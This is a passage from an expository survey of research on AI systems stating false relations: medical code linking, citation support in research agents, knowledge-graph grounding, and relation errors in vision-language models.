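Many of the errors may come from the search, which used only the phrase and not the sentence around it. If the right concept was not among the five candidates, the model could not select it. Short abbreviations for blood tests, such as "MCV", are common in these notes and don't look much like the full name of a concept. Born and colleagues deliberately kept the search simple because they wanted to measure its effect on invention rather than build the best system. They do not report how often the five candidates included the right concept, so it is unclear how many errors came from the search and how many from the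 model's choice.

The drop in precision also needs some caution because the overlap score rose. For each code, this score divides the number of characters that both the model and the reference label with that code by the number that either one does. It is then averaged over codes, so a rare code counts as much as a common one. Retrieval may have helped with rare concepts that have descriptive names and hurt with common abbreviations, but the study did not test this. Without retrieval, models given the exact phrases to code chose the right code only 30% to 45% of the time. Precision of about 70% in the mention setting may therefore mean that models free to choose their own phrases chose easy ones.

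Many of the wrong codes were for concepts close to the correct ones. With retrieval, a version of the overlap score that gives partial credit for related concepts rose from 17–27% to 41–45%. The reference labels can be very specific. For the abbreviation "Creat", the original data used the code for measuring creatinine, while the revised data used the code for measuring it in blood serum.

The revised labels came largely from a commercial program sold by Emtelligent, where all the researchers work. The researchers acknowledge that this favors their product, which scored 92% on precision, and they present its score as an upper limit rather than a fair comparison. KIRI, an open-source, dictionary-based program, is a better comparison, although they retrained it on the revised labels. It scored 77% and never invents codes, so a system can use only real codes and still make mostly correct links.

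None of this affects the count of codes that don't exist, but a short program could reject most of them and would be simpler than retrieval. The last digit of every SNOMED code is a check digit calculated from the others, and nearly all the distinct invented codes broke the catalogue's format rules, mostly at this digit. The program could also reject codes from other catalogues that use a different format. For example, GPT-5.2 labeled "MCV", a measure of red blood cell size, with the LOINC code for the largest dimension of a tumor. The program could not catch a valid SNOMED code attached to the wrong phrase.

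### Do the cited sources support the claims?

Some legal publishers promised that their research tools would avoid hallucinations because the tools retrieved real cases. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, first released in 2024) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. It counted a response as hallucinated if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. These were different systems, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of retrieval alone, but having real cases in the database did not guarantee correct statements about them.

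Most of the legal questions in HalluHard come from that earlier test. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 30% with search is an average over all four fields and counts claims instead of responses, so it doesn't show whether legal answers have improved. It does show that models from late 2025 still often misstated their sources.

Research agents give a more detailed picture. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models with web search 130 research questions. Software fetched every page that the resulting reports cited. It checked whether the link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. These are some of the results:

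| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a few links will nearly always find a working page on the right subject, which makes the report look more reliable than it is. As with the medical codes, the linked entity is usually real, but the relation is often wrong or unsupported.

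Onweller and colleagues found that cited pages supported fewer of a search agent's claims when the agent was allowed more tool calls. At a limit of 2 calls, the pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims, compared with 46% at a limit of 10 and 17% at 150. Claude Opus 4.6's figure fell more slowly, from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages remained relevant at every limit.

Their explanation is that a model with many passages in its prompt mixes up facts from different sources, which would produce links that no document states. But the scores would be the same if the model stated a true fact and cited the wrong source, and those two errors have very different consequences for a reader.

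The scoring was also strict. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, did not mention it, or left the judge uncertain, so "unsupported" includes many claims that may be true. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software tested it against every uncited sentence before it, so a writer who meant it to cover only the last sentence would lose points for the others.

Other tests give very different rates. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), OpenAI's Deep Research had a citation accuracy of 78% on a benchmark of 100 doctoral-level tasks, and Claude with search had 94%. On another benchmark, drawn from questions people had asked Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The tasks, systems and scoring all differ, so no single figure describes how often an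 agent's sources support its claims.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to check whether the documents contain enough information before answering. *Sufficient Context* also tested a method that combines this check with the model's confidence and withholds doubtful answers. Among the questions that models still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2 to 10%.

A strict rule would also discard some correct answers. The models in that study answered many questions correctly even when the text was insufficient, presumably from memory. In the worked example at the start of this section, refusing every question without a good passage would cut errors from 16 to 4 per hundred questions, but it would also leave 20 questions unanswered, 8 of which the model would have got right.

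Developers can also require the model to quote its source, so that software can check by matching that the quoted words appear in the document. Fan and colleagues required verbatim quotations and still found hallucination rates of 30% to 38% with search. They did not run the same test without quotations, so the size of any benefit is unknown. A genuine quotation can also fail to support the claim next to it. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a program replaced unsupported claims with sentences from the source. It replaced a statement about a place's ambiance with an accurate but unrelated sentence about its menu.

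Quoting also rules out some useful answers, because no single quotation states a relation that follows only from two documents together.

The remaining approach is to check the draft after the model has written it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compared programs that deleted unsupported claims with ones that could also rewrite them. The version that wrote its own corrections lowered the share of answers judged hallucinatory. The reduction was 28 percentage points when a Qwen model was the judge, 21 with a Llama model and less than 2 with a Gemma model. All three reductions are statistically significant, but they vary too much for any one of them to be quoted as the size of the effect.

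Deleting claims left fewer hallucinations than rewriting them, according to every judge, but it also removed more correct material. For example, one sentence combined an unsupported date with a detail that the source supported. Deletion removed both, while the programs that could edit kept the supported detail. In another case, the rewriting program corrected a section name in a set of instructions and left the instruction readable.

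Checking also takes time. Fan and colleagues' program runs up to five rounds of searches for each claim and usually downloads up to two web pages and a PDF in each round. The search fees for ten responses, containing about 120 claims, were roughly $0.11, plus the cost of running the model that judges the claims. Two postgraduates needed about ten hours to check a similar set by hand. The program's judgment of whether the source supported the claim matched theirs 88% of the time.

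## Do knowledge graphs work better than text?

A page may mention two people without stating how they are related, leaving a model to infer the relation from the wording. A knowledge graph stores the relation explicitly, as a triple of two entities and a named relation. Software can follow these relations from one entity to the next, and a reader can trace an answer back through them. Graphs therefore seem well suited to reducing fabricated relations.

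Pirrò (2026), in *The Graph Language*, gives the example of a question about which American presidents had a father who was also president. Suppose a graph contains five triples:

1. (George W. Bush, father, George H. W. Bush)
2. (George W. Bush, position held, US president)
3. (George H. W. Bush, position held, US president)
4. (Barack Obama, father, Barack Obama Sr.)
5. (Barack Obama, position held, US president)

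To answer the question, software follows the "father" link from each president and checks whether the father held the same office. George W. Bush's father, George H. W. Bush, did. The graph has no link from Barack Obama's father, Barack Obama Sr., to the office, and it doesn't name George H. W. Bush's father. The answer is George W. Bush, and the first three triples are the evidence.

That answer is correct but incomplete. John Quincy Adams was also a president's son, and this graph leaves him out.

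### From a graph to an answer

In the simplest design, software finds the entities named in the question, collects the triples around them and copies those triples into the prompt as text. As with retrieved passages, the model could still answer "Barack Obama" with all five triples in the prompt.

In other designs, the model explores the graph itself. *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three such systems. In Think-on-Graph, the model repeatedly extends its search paths until it has enough information. In StructGPT, the model alternates between reasoning and reading the graph through special functions. In Readi, the model first proposes a whole path, such as "father, then position held", and software looks for it in the graph. If a step has no match, the model revises the path.

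A stricter design limits what the model can output. Pirrò's system, GRALAN, answers by choosing among the entities in the retrieved part of the graph. Software can also limit the model to paths that exist in the graph, so that from Barack Obama it can follow only "father" or "position held". Either restriction prevents the model from inventing a president, but it can still wrongly choose Obama, who is in the graph and has a real link to "US president".

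The last design lets the model write freely and then checks the draft. *KEA Explain* (2025) turns the draft into triples and compares them with a graph based on Wikidata and Wikipedia. A link missing from that graph may still be true, as with any such reference.

### A benchmark that lacks the key figure

Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, tested five models on 150 questions about drugs, genes and the brain. Without a graph, hallucination rates ranged from 7% for GPT-5.1 to 30% for BioGPT, a model specialized in biomedicine. They conclude that grounding in a graph substantially reduces hallucination, but they give no hallucination rate with the graph. They do report how often answers exactly matched the reference, and the last two columns average those results over simple, multi-step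 and reasoning questions, weighted by the number of each.

| Model | Hallucination rate without graph | Exact match without graph | Exact match with graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7% | 83.6% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 15% | 74.1% | 77.6% |
| Qwen | 18% | 62.9% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 | 22% | 64.4% | 65.0% |
| BioGPT | 30% | 52.3% | 56.1% |

The gains range from 0.6 to 6.1 points. On the reasoning questions, Llama 3 and Qwen did 2 points worse with the graph.

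The design also favors the graph and would have almost guaranteed it a low hallucination rate. The reference answers came from the same graphs that the models could query, and any claim missing from the graphs counted as a hallucination, even if it was true. With the graph, each model wrote a formal query and a database executed it. A failed query produced an empty answer, which can't contain a hallucination.

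A query with valid syntax can still follow the wrong links. About 89% of BioGPT's queries had valid syntax, but only 63% returned the same result as the reference query. Most of the other valid queries presumably followed the wrong links between real entities.

### Giving models the same facts in different forms

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, controlled the information more carefully. The study asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 125 questions based on Wikidata. Each question came with 50 triples, including those on the path to the answer and others about nearby entities. Answers were scored by F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

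| Facts in the prompt | Model may also use its own knowledge | Model must use only the facts |
|---|---|---|
| The right triples | 0.627 | 0.579 |
| None | 0.299 | 0.035 |
| Triples about something else | 0.231 | 0.005 |

Each column shows the effect of the graph under one instruction. In the first column, the right triples more than doubled the F1 score. Unrelated triples lowered it slightly compared with no triples, though two of the six models were unaffected. F1 doesn't distinguish a refusal from a false answer, so these figures measure accuracy rather than fabrication.

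Comparing models with and without a graph can mislead if their instructions also differ. Canedo first compared models that had the graph and the strict instruction with models that had neither, and the graph seemed to do harm on questions three or four links long. When both groups had the strict instruction, the graph helped on questions of up to three links, and the result for four was inconclusive. Canedo retracted the earlier finding.

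The study also presented the same triples in seven formats, from sentences to graph database notations. On questions that needed one link, the best and worst formats differed by 0.234, apparently because only some formats gave the relation a readable name. On questions that needed three links, the difference was 0.036. The two sets of questions came from different benchmarks, so the number of links may not explain why the gap was smaller. But there is no sign that a model reasons better over several links when they are written in graph notation instead of sentences.

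Performance depended on having the whole path to the answer in the prompt. Canedo kept that path in the prompt and replaced more and more of the other triples with unrelated ones. F1 changed by only 0.003 even when about half the prompt was unrelated. Showing the model the triples for one step at a time, instead of all of them at once, lowered F1 by 0.057, although software, not the model, had divided the questions into steps.

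If a graph helps, then, it probably does so mainly by finding the path. *TRACE* (2026) offers some support. It describes a system that uses notes linked in a graph to answer questions about long conversations. Removing the graph but keeping the notes lowered scores on two tests by about 6 points. The links must have helped, either by leading the search to the right notes or by showing the model how the notes were related.

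### Text against a graph made from the same text

Canedo selected the triples using queries already known to be correct, so the results don't reflect search errors. Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) tested the whole process with Llama 3.1 8B in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*. In one condition, Llama received passages of text. In others, it received triples from a graph that GPT-4o-mini had built from the same documents, with or without the text the triples came from. Another method, HippoRAG2, used the graph only to find passages and gave Llama the original text.

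| What the model received | Single-step questions (F1 out of 100) | Multi-step questions (F1 out of 100) | Unanswerable questions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 64.8 | 60.0 | 96.0% |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 98.7% |
| Triples and source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 97.3% |
| Passages found through the graph | 61.0 | 63.0 | 85.7% |

Triples alone did badly, probably because the graph contained only about 65% of the answer entities from the documents. Using the graph to find passages worked better, gaining 3 points on multi-step questions but losing nearly 4 on single-step ones.

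The last column comes closest to measuring fabrication, because the correct reply to these questions was that the documents did not contain enough information. The model gave this reply less often when a graph had selected the passages. Another method, which supplied summaries of groups of related entities, got only 19% of these questions right. A graph can therefore help a model answer more questions but also make it fabricate more when the documents don't contain the answer.

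Canedo did not test retrieved documents, and Han and colleagues did not test the model without them, so neither study compares all three options for the same model. Other comparisons of text and graphs disagree. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) retested three popular graph methods with a new evaluation procedure and reached very different conclusions from the published ones. Han and colleagues found one source of such disagreement, which is that when a model judges two summaries, the result can depend heavily on their order.

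*LinearRAG* (2025) attributes weak results from graph methods to irrelevant material. In its tests, graph methods found somewhat more of the needed evidence than ordinary text search, but they scored 37% to 55% for relevance, compared with 63% for text search. Canedo's finding that irrelevant triples did no measurable harm casts some doubt on this explanation. The explanation may still hold for passages of text, which are longer and can mislead in more ways.

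### Wrong answers from the right triples

Two studies from 2026 examined the errors that remain when a model has access to a knowledge graph. In one, Zhu and colleagues had people label whole responses from Readi, Think-on-Graph and StructGPT. A response counted as hallucinated if it contained any statement that the facts or the retrieved triples contradicted or did not support. On average, 30% of the responses were hallucinated.

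In one case, the task was to name a business conference sponsored by PLS Inc. The retrieved triples listed MarketMakers as a business conference with that sponsor. The model instead answered Dealmakers Expo because "it sounds like a business-focused event". PLS Inc did sponsor the Expo, but the model inferred the type of event from its name.

In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) used software that let Llama 4 Scout name only entities in the retrieved part of the graph or reply "unknown", so the model could not invent an entity. They labeled each entity in an answer separately by comparing it with a list of correct answers. About 40% of the entities the model named were wrong even when a correct answer was available.

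| Question set | Questions with a correct answer retrieved | Wrong entities when it was retrieved | F1 if every answer is flagged | F1 of KG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 63.0% | 38.7% | 65.9 | 82.0 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 39.9% | 42.4% | 83.5 | 87.4 |
| PUGG (Polish) | 47.7% | 42.5% | 83.5 | 84.3 |

The same thing happened when models chose medical codes from a list of real ones. Some of the errors may come from missing facts, because the retrieved triples could include the answer without every link that leads to it. A true answer missing from the reference list would also count as wrong. But the model's failure was clearer when no correct answer was available, because it replied "unknown" to only 39% to 55% of those questions.

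Both groups built a detector from a graph neural network, which passes information along the links of a graph. Zhu and colleagues' detector, LUCID, uses the model's attention to each entity and relation, and how closely each relation matches the question, to predict whether the response contains any hallucination. Its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.81 across nine tests, and in three of them an existing method scored slightly higher.

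A detector of this quality can still save money. When Zhu and colleagues sent only the doubtful answers from a small Qwen model to a much larger one, overall accuracy was within about 1% of what the larger model achieved alone, and the cost fell by 55%.

KG-Guard works without access to the model's internals. It marks the entities named in the question and the proposed answers, adds the question to the graph as an extra node, and classifies each answer using the nodes around it. The table compares it with a rule that flags every answer. KG-Guard's advantage was large on WebQSP but small on the other two sets, where about 72% of the proposed answers were wrong, so flagging everything scored well. On all three sets, KG-Guard ranked answers by how suspicious they were much better than chance.

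Sawczyn and colleagues gave the model a list of the answers KG-Guard had flagged and had it answer again, up to five times. The share of questions with exactly the right set of answers rose from 43–51% to 60–69%, not counting questions the model had declined. Retrying works only if a correct answer is already in the retrieved triples, because the software does not search again.

### When a model builds the graph

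Having experts curate a graph by hand is slow, so developers often use a program to extract triples from documents. If the program extracts a false link, the graph stores it in the same form as a true one, and later answers can cite it as evidence. One of the five graphs that Sarabadani and colleagues used came from a language model. Their reference answers came from the graphs, so a fabricated link could have counted as a correct answer. Canedo warns that models do not detect a wrong set of triples, so anyone who can write to the graph can influence the answers.

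*The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction* (Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber, 2024) measured how well two specialized programs extract triples. With good training data, 93% of the triples extracted from sentences were correct, and the program found 93% of those it should have. On whole documents, 90% were correct, but the program found only 69% of those it should have. These errors compound when an answer depends on several links.

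A model reviewing triples can be misled by how they are worded. *OMNIA* (2026) describes a method for filling gaps in a graph, in which a model turns each candidate triple into a sentence. The model changed the meaning of 38 of 500 candidates when given a simple instruction, but preserved all 500 when explicitly told not to rephrase false facts. If a reviewer approved one of the altered sentences, the graph could store the original false triple.

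Fabrications can also enter earlier, through the examples that teach a program to extract relations. Developers sometimes give a language model a list of triples and ask it to write a matching text. Given (Ted, lives in, New York), the model might add that the city has 8.4 million inhabitants. The text then states a relation that is missing from the labels. Rogulsky and colleagues call such an addition relevant if the program is supposed to extract that kind of relation, and irrelevant otherwise. They compared programs trained on matched and mismatched examples:

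| Training examples | Correct among extracted triples | Found among triples present |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with fairly complete labels | 89.9% | 68.8% |
| Documents with many labels missing | 94.9% | 29.6% |
| Sentences with complete labels | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| Sentences with some labels removed | 91.4% | 73.9% |
| Sentences with relevant, unlabeled text added | 93.1% | 73.0% |
| Sentences with irrelevant text added | 92.6% | 91.0% |

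Relevant additions caused nearly all the harm. Recall, the share of triples found, fell by 39.2 percentage points for documents and 19.1 for sentences with labels removed. Irrelevant additions lowered it by only 2 points. When a text states a birth date that its labels omit, the program learns to skip birth dates. It then omits true links more than it adds false ones, which is why the share of extracted triples that were correct barely fell, and rose for documents.

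Rogulsky and colleagues used a language model to generate only the irrelevant additions. They simulated the relevant ones, which were the harmful cases, by removing labels, joining unrelated texts or using an older dataset with incomplete labels. These methods create the same mismatch as a fabrication, but they don't show how often a model's training texts would contain one.

### Where a graph is worth the effort

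A graph is most useful in a closed domain, where it can contain nearly all the relevant facts. *HG-RAG* (2026) reports average hallucination rates of about 2% to 4% for a system that searched graphs of small invented worlds. The rate reached 12.5% for simple facts in the medium-sized worlds, although those answers got full marks for accuracy. The model probably added unsupported details to correct answers.

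Few real subjects are covered so completely, but a company's parts catalogue or a curated drug database can come close. There, people already maintain the links, and a query can combine several to answer a question that no single page covers. For an open-ended subject, the evidence favors keeping the original text and using the graph to search it. *PAGE-RAG* (2026) recommends this approach and finds that graph paths help most when software uses them only for questions that need them. Han and colleagues also improved results by choosing between text and graph by question type, or by combining evidence from both.

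For simple questions about ordinary documents, a graph is often not worth building. Han and colleagues found that graph methods often took longer to build and search and needed more storage. The graph also needs cleaning. In *PAGE-RAG*, the raw graph of one long text contained 4,300 entities, which the full system reduced to 1,919. Someone must repeat this work as the documents change and remove links that are no longer true. If a company replaces its chief executive and nobody updates the graph, the old triple looks the same as a current one.

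## Does seeing the things described prevent false relations?

One explanation for fabricated relations is that a model trained on text has only words to work from. It has learned how "Obama" and "Honolulu" appear among other words, but it has never encountered the person or the place, so nothing ties its sentences to the facts. Documents and knowledge graphs just give it more words. If this explanation is right, a model that can see what it describes should rarely state false relations.

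### A dictionary with no way out

The explanation draws on an argument from the psychologist Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would never find out what any character meant, because every entry would lead to more unknown characters. Harnad thought that a program that manipulates symbols only by their shape is in the same position. Its output, like a book, has meaning for the people who read it, but not for the program.

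His solution starts with the senses. Someone who sees horses forms internal copies of their shapes and learns which features distinguish them from donkeys. The word "horse" then names whatever has those features. Other words can gain this connection to the world through descriptions. Someone who recognizes horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight after being told it is "a horse with stripes". Relatively few words may need a direct connection, since *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space* (2009) reports that about 10% of a dictionary's words are enough to define the rest.

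Harnad's argument was about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that these models face a similar problem. The paper retells a thought experiment by Bender and Koller in which two castaways on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and replies to both people. Its messages may look sensible, but it doesn't know what "coconut" refers to.

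Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings of "grounding". Epistemic grounding connects a model to documents or a database. Sensorimotor grounding links words to stored perceptions and movements, relational grounding links words to other words, and communicative grounding is how speakers reach a shared understanding. They argue that these four link one representation to another and don't explain how any representation connects to the world. The vector grounding problem concerns the fifth, referential grounding, which is the connection between a representation and the thing it is about.

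They think that some text-only models can have this connection, for two reasons:

- **Text carries information about the world,** because the people who wrote it have dealt with the world. Most people have never handled enriched uranium, yet they can refer to it because they learned about it from others.
- **Human feedback sets a standard outside language.** Predicting the next word is a task within language. But when developers reward truthful answers during post-training, a model can fail by a standard that depends on how things are.

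Others disagree about how much this explains. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) maintains that ChatGPT lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, but suggests that regularities that emerge in language at very large scale help it do so well anyway. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models could be just as successful without referential grounding. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), any such grounding arises because people use words to refer to things, which leaves traces in language that training can turn into stable numerical relations inside a model.

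### Meaning and truth

This debate is about whether a model's words mean anything, which is a separate question from whether grounded words produce true statements. The philosophical argument gives no reason to expect that they do, since even a false sentence about Obama has to refer to him. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that representing something requires the possibility of error, and that a system's accuracy is irrelevant to whether its representations are grounded. They compare this to prey animals, whose internal states still represent predators even though the animals often react to ones that aren't there, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator.

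They also deny that pictures are either necessary or sufficient for meaning. CLIP learns to match images with captions, but nothing in its training rewards true statements. They consider a text-only model trained with human feedback a better candidate for referential grounding.

Images might prevent errors whether or not they give a model's words meaning. Researchers can test this with vision-language models, which answer questions about an image. Such a model typically has an encoder that turns patches of the image into vectors, a module that converts those vectors into a form the language model can process, and the language model itself. Like a retrieved document, the image changes the probabilities of the next token but doesn't restrict the answer to what the image shows.

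### The right objects with the wrong link

In image description, a relation hallucination is a false claim about how objects that are really in the picture are related. For example, a model may describe a man as riding a bike when he is walking beside it.

Wu, Ji and colleagues built R-Bench, an early test with 11,651 yes-or-no questions about photographs (*Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, 2024). They tested four small open models of the time on equal numbers of questions with "yes" and "no" as the right answer. LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered 71% of the questions about relations and 78% of those about which objects were present. The best of the four, Qwen-VL, scored 79% on relations and 87% on objects.

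The models did much worse when a question marked two objects with colored boxes. Their accuracy was 52% to 59%, barely better than guessing, even though they correctly named the object in a box at least 70% of the time in a separate test. Evidently, they could identify both objects and still get the relation between them wrong.

Wu and colleagues traced many errors to things that often occur together in the captions used for training, much as in text models. They describe three kinds of co-occurrence:

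- **Two relations.** People who hold hair dryers are usually drying their hair. LLaVA stated that a person was drying her hair when she was only holding the dryer.
- **A subject and a relation.** Soccer players kick balls. Shown a cat in a soccer uniform with a ball, LLaVA wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether a soccer player was kicking the ball. It answered correctly when the question mentioned a cat instead.
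- **A relation and an object.** Bikes usually appear with riders. The models had trouble distinguishing riding a bike from walking one, but could easily distinguish a bike from a motorbike.

The captions also mention objects more often than relations. In a widely used set of about 592,000 captions, the average caption has 3.6 object words and 1.3 relation words. Nearly 98,000 captions have no relation word, while only 419 have no object word.

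The share of errors in ordinary image descriptions that involve relations depends on how people count them. For *ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025), 211 people marked errors in about 6,900 image descriptions from 12 models. Wrong relations made up 8% of GPT-4o's errors and 7% to 11% of the errors from two Qwen models. As with text, the category is narrow. If a model describes a dog on the couch where there is a cat, that counts as an object error, although "dog on couch" is also a false relation. *ChainMPQ* (Wu, Wang and Cai, 2025) puts the share at nearly 40% and credits the figure to a test called Reefknot. But Reefknot's questions are all about relations, so its error rates can't show what share of all errors involve them.

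### How wording can outweigh the picture

The cat example shows the effect of wording clearly, because the picture stayed the same and only the name for the animal changed. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, measure how strongly a model leans towards "yes" with the margin

m = log p(yes) − log p(no)

They calculate it once with the image and once with the text alone. The difference between the two is what the image contributes.

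In an example with made-up numbers, a model is asked whether the person with the hair dryer is drying her hair. Without the picture, the margin might be +2.0, which makes "yes" about seven times as probable as "no", because people with hair dryers are usually drying their hair. The picture shows the dryer hanging at her side, which lowers the margin by 1.5, to +0.5. "Yes" is still about 1.6 times as probable as "no", so the model answers incorrectly. If the picture had lowered the margin by 3.0, to −1.0, the model would have answered "no".

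Wu, Ji and colleagues found more direct signs of this habit using pictures that contradict common sense. One showed a motorcycle with a single wheel, and a model answered that it had two. No model got more than half of such questions right, though the whole test used only about 20 images, including optical illusions.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement*, studied why a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 misdescribes actions in images. They conclude that the main cause is too little attention to the image. The image made up 88% of the input tokens, yet after the first two layers it received only 4% to 16% of the attention from the last token, the position from which the model computes its next word. These figures alone don't establish the cause, since most patches of an image are irrelevant to any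 one question and may need little attention. The better evidence is that answers became more accurate when they increased attention to the relevant patches.

### Positions, actions and newer models

*Reefknot* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of 21,880 questions built from more than 11,000 photographs. Perceptual questions are about position, such as whether a boy is behind a sofa. Cognitive questions are mostly about actions, such as whether he is eating. The table gives error rates. The GPT-5.1 figures come from *When Relations Break* (Shin, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), which used a smaller selection of the questions, so they are only roughly comparable to the others.

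| Type of question | LLaVA 13B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, yes or no | 41% | 33% | 28% |
| Action, yes or no | 34% | 26% | 19% |
| Position, multiple choice | 59% | 41% | 26% |
| Action, multiple choice | 29% | 12% | 5% |
| Position, open-ended | 49% | 43% | – |
| Action, open-ended | 54% | 49% | – |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that models consistently make more errors about positions. They suggest that training captions describe what people are doing but leave out obvious facts about where things are. This fits the caption counts from R-Bench, where only about a fifth of the relation words were spatial.

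But the pattern isn't consistent, since half of the 12 models in their study did worse on actions when the questions were open-ended. The multiple-choice results may overstate the models' ability, because the three wrong options were chosen at random. If the options for a boy and a pizza are "eating", "driving", "wearing" and "parked on", a model can pick the right one without looking at the picture. Language habits that cause errors elsewhere would then raise the score. Positions are harder to guess this way, because a cup can plausibly be on, behind or beside a plate.

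Shin and colleagues tested three commercial models from 2025, whereas most studies of relation errors have tested only small open models. Besides R-Bench and Reefknot, they used MMRel, a collection of more than 10,000 questions about positions, actions and comparisons. They asked each question about the original image and again after rotating it 90 degrees clockwise. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after the rotation.

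| Test | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Bench | 80% → 79% | 76% → 49% | 80% → 73% |
| MMRel | 90% → 59% | 91% → 53% | 64% → 30% |
| Reefknot, yes or no | 77% → 73% | 75% → 72% | 72% → 65% |
| Reefknot, multiple choice | 89% → 83% | 86% → 81% | 80% → 73% |

Even with upright images, the three models got 20% to 24% of the R-Bench questions wrong. Some of these errors may come from faults in the test. LLaVA-Next, an open model with 8 billion parameters, also scored 80%, and it would be surprising if much larger models had no advantage. Wu, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-checked questions may still contain mistakes. On MMRel, GPT-5.1 and Gemini reached about 90%, so the best models from 2025 could answer most questions about relations when the picture was upright.

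### Turned and blurred pictures

The smaller models' scores on R-Bench fell less than Gemini's did. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, for example, fell from 78.0% to 72.1% when the image was turned by 90 degrees. That drop is bigger than it seems, because a model could probably score about 65% by always answering "yes", which is the right answer to 65% of the full set of R-Bench questions about whole images. DeepSeek's Janus scored 64.66% whichever way the image was turned, as it would if it answered "yes" every time.

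The large drops on MMRel should be read with caution for a different reason. Turning a picture on its side makes a cup to the left of a plate appear above it. Shin and colleagues kept the original answers, on the grounds that people mentally turn the picture upright. A model that accurately described the picture as shown would therefore lose points. This could explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 30% on yes-or-no questions.

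This explanation is less likely to apply to the errors about actions, because a boy eating pizza is still eating it when the picture is on its side. Telling GPT-5.1 about the rotation hardly improved its answers on Reefknot, but straightening the images brought its scores within half a percentage point of its original results. A small program did the straightening and detected the orientation correctly more than 99% of the time.

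Blurring the picture had a similar effect, lowering GPT-5.1's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about positions from 74% to 62%, but on those about actions only from 95% to 92%. This fits the suspicion that models can answer many action questions from the words alone, although actions may also be easier to make out in a blurred picture.

### Making the picture count for more

Qin and colleagues' method first finds the part of the image that matters to the question. It gives the model a question about a man who "holds" a surfboard, then one about a man who "rides" it, and identifies the attention heads that shift most between the two. These heads tend to focus on the relevant area, such as the man's hands. The method then increases the attention that a layer's heads give to that area, excluding background that the least sensitive heads also focus on.

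For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, this raised accuracy on actions in MMRel's real photographs from 71% to 78%. On R-Bench, the gain was only 1 point for questions about the whole image but 12 points for questions about particular objects. A method designed to prevent invented objects can make false relations more common. One such method, which compares the model's output for the original image with its output for a distorted one, lowered the MMRel score to 65%.

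Wu, Wang and Cai instead break the question into steps. To check whether a dog is chasing a disc, their software asks where the dog is, where the disc is, what the dog is interacting with, what is acting on the disc and how the two are related. It carries forward both the answers and the areas of the image that the model attended to, then asks the original question. These are the shares of correct answers on MMRel:

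| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added method | 59% | 66% | 71% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning in words | 62% | 67% | 72% |
| Zheng and colleagues' correction | 64% | 71% | 74% |
| Questions about the image, step by step | 65% | 74% | 75% |

A method that returns to the picture at each step gained 3 to 7 points on R-Bench. Reasoning in words alone helped little, which suggests that the gain comes from returning to the picture. The method requires five extra questions for every answer.

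When Zheng and colleagues asked a model whether a boy was eating pizza, the right answer was more probable through most of its 40 layers, and the wrong one overtook it only in the last few. Their correction, in the third row, therefore adjusts the final probabilities with those from an earlier layer, but only when the model's uncertainty is high. In their own test, it cut LLaVA 13B's error rate from 40% to 22% on MMRel, but only from 37% to 35% on Reefknot. Wu, Wang and Cai measured much smaller gains on MMRel, of 3 to 5 points, though they used different models.

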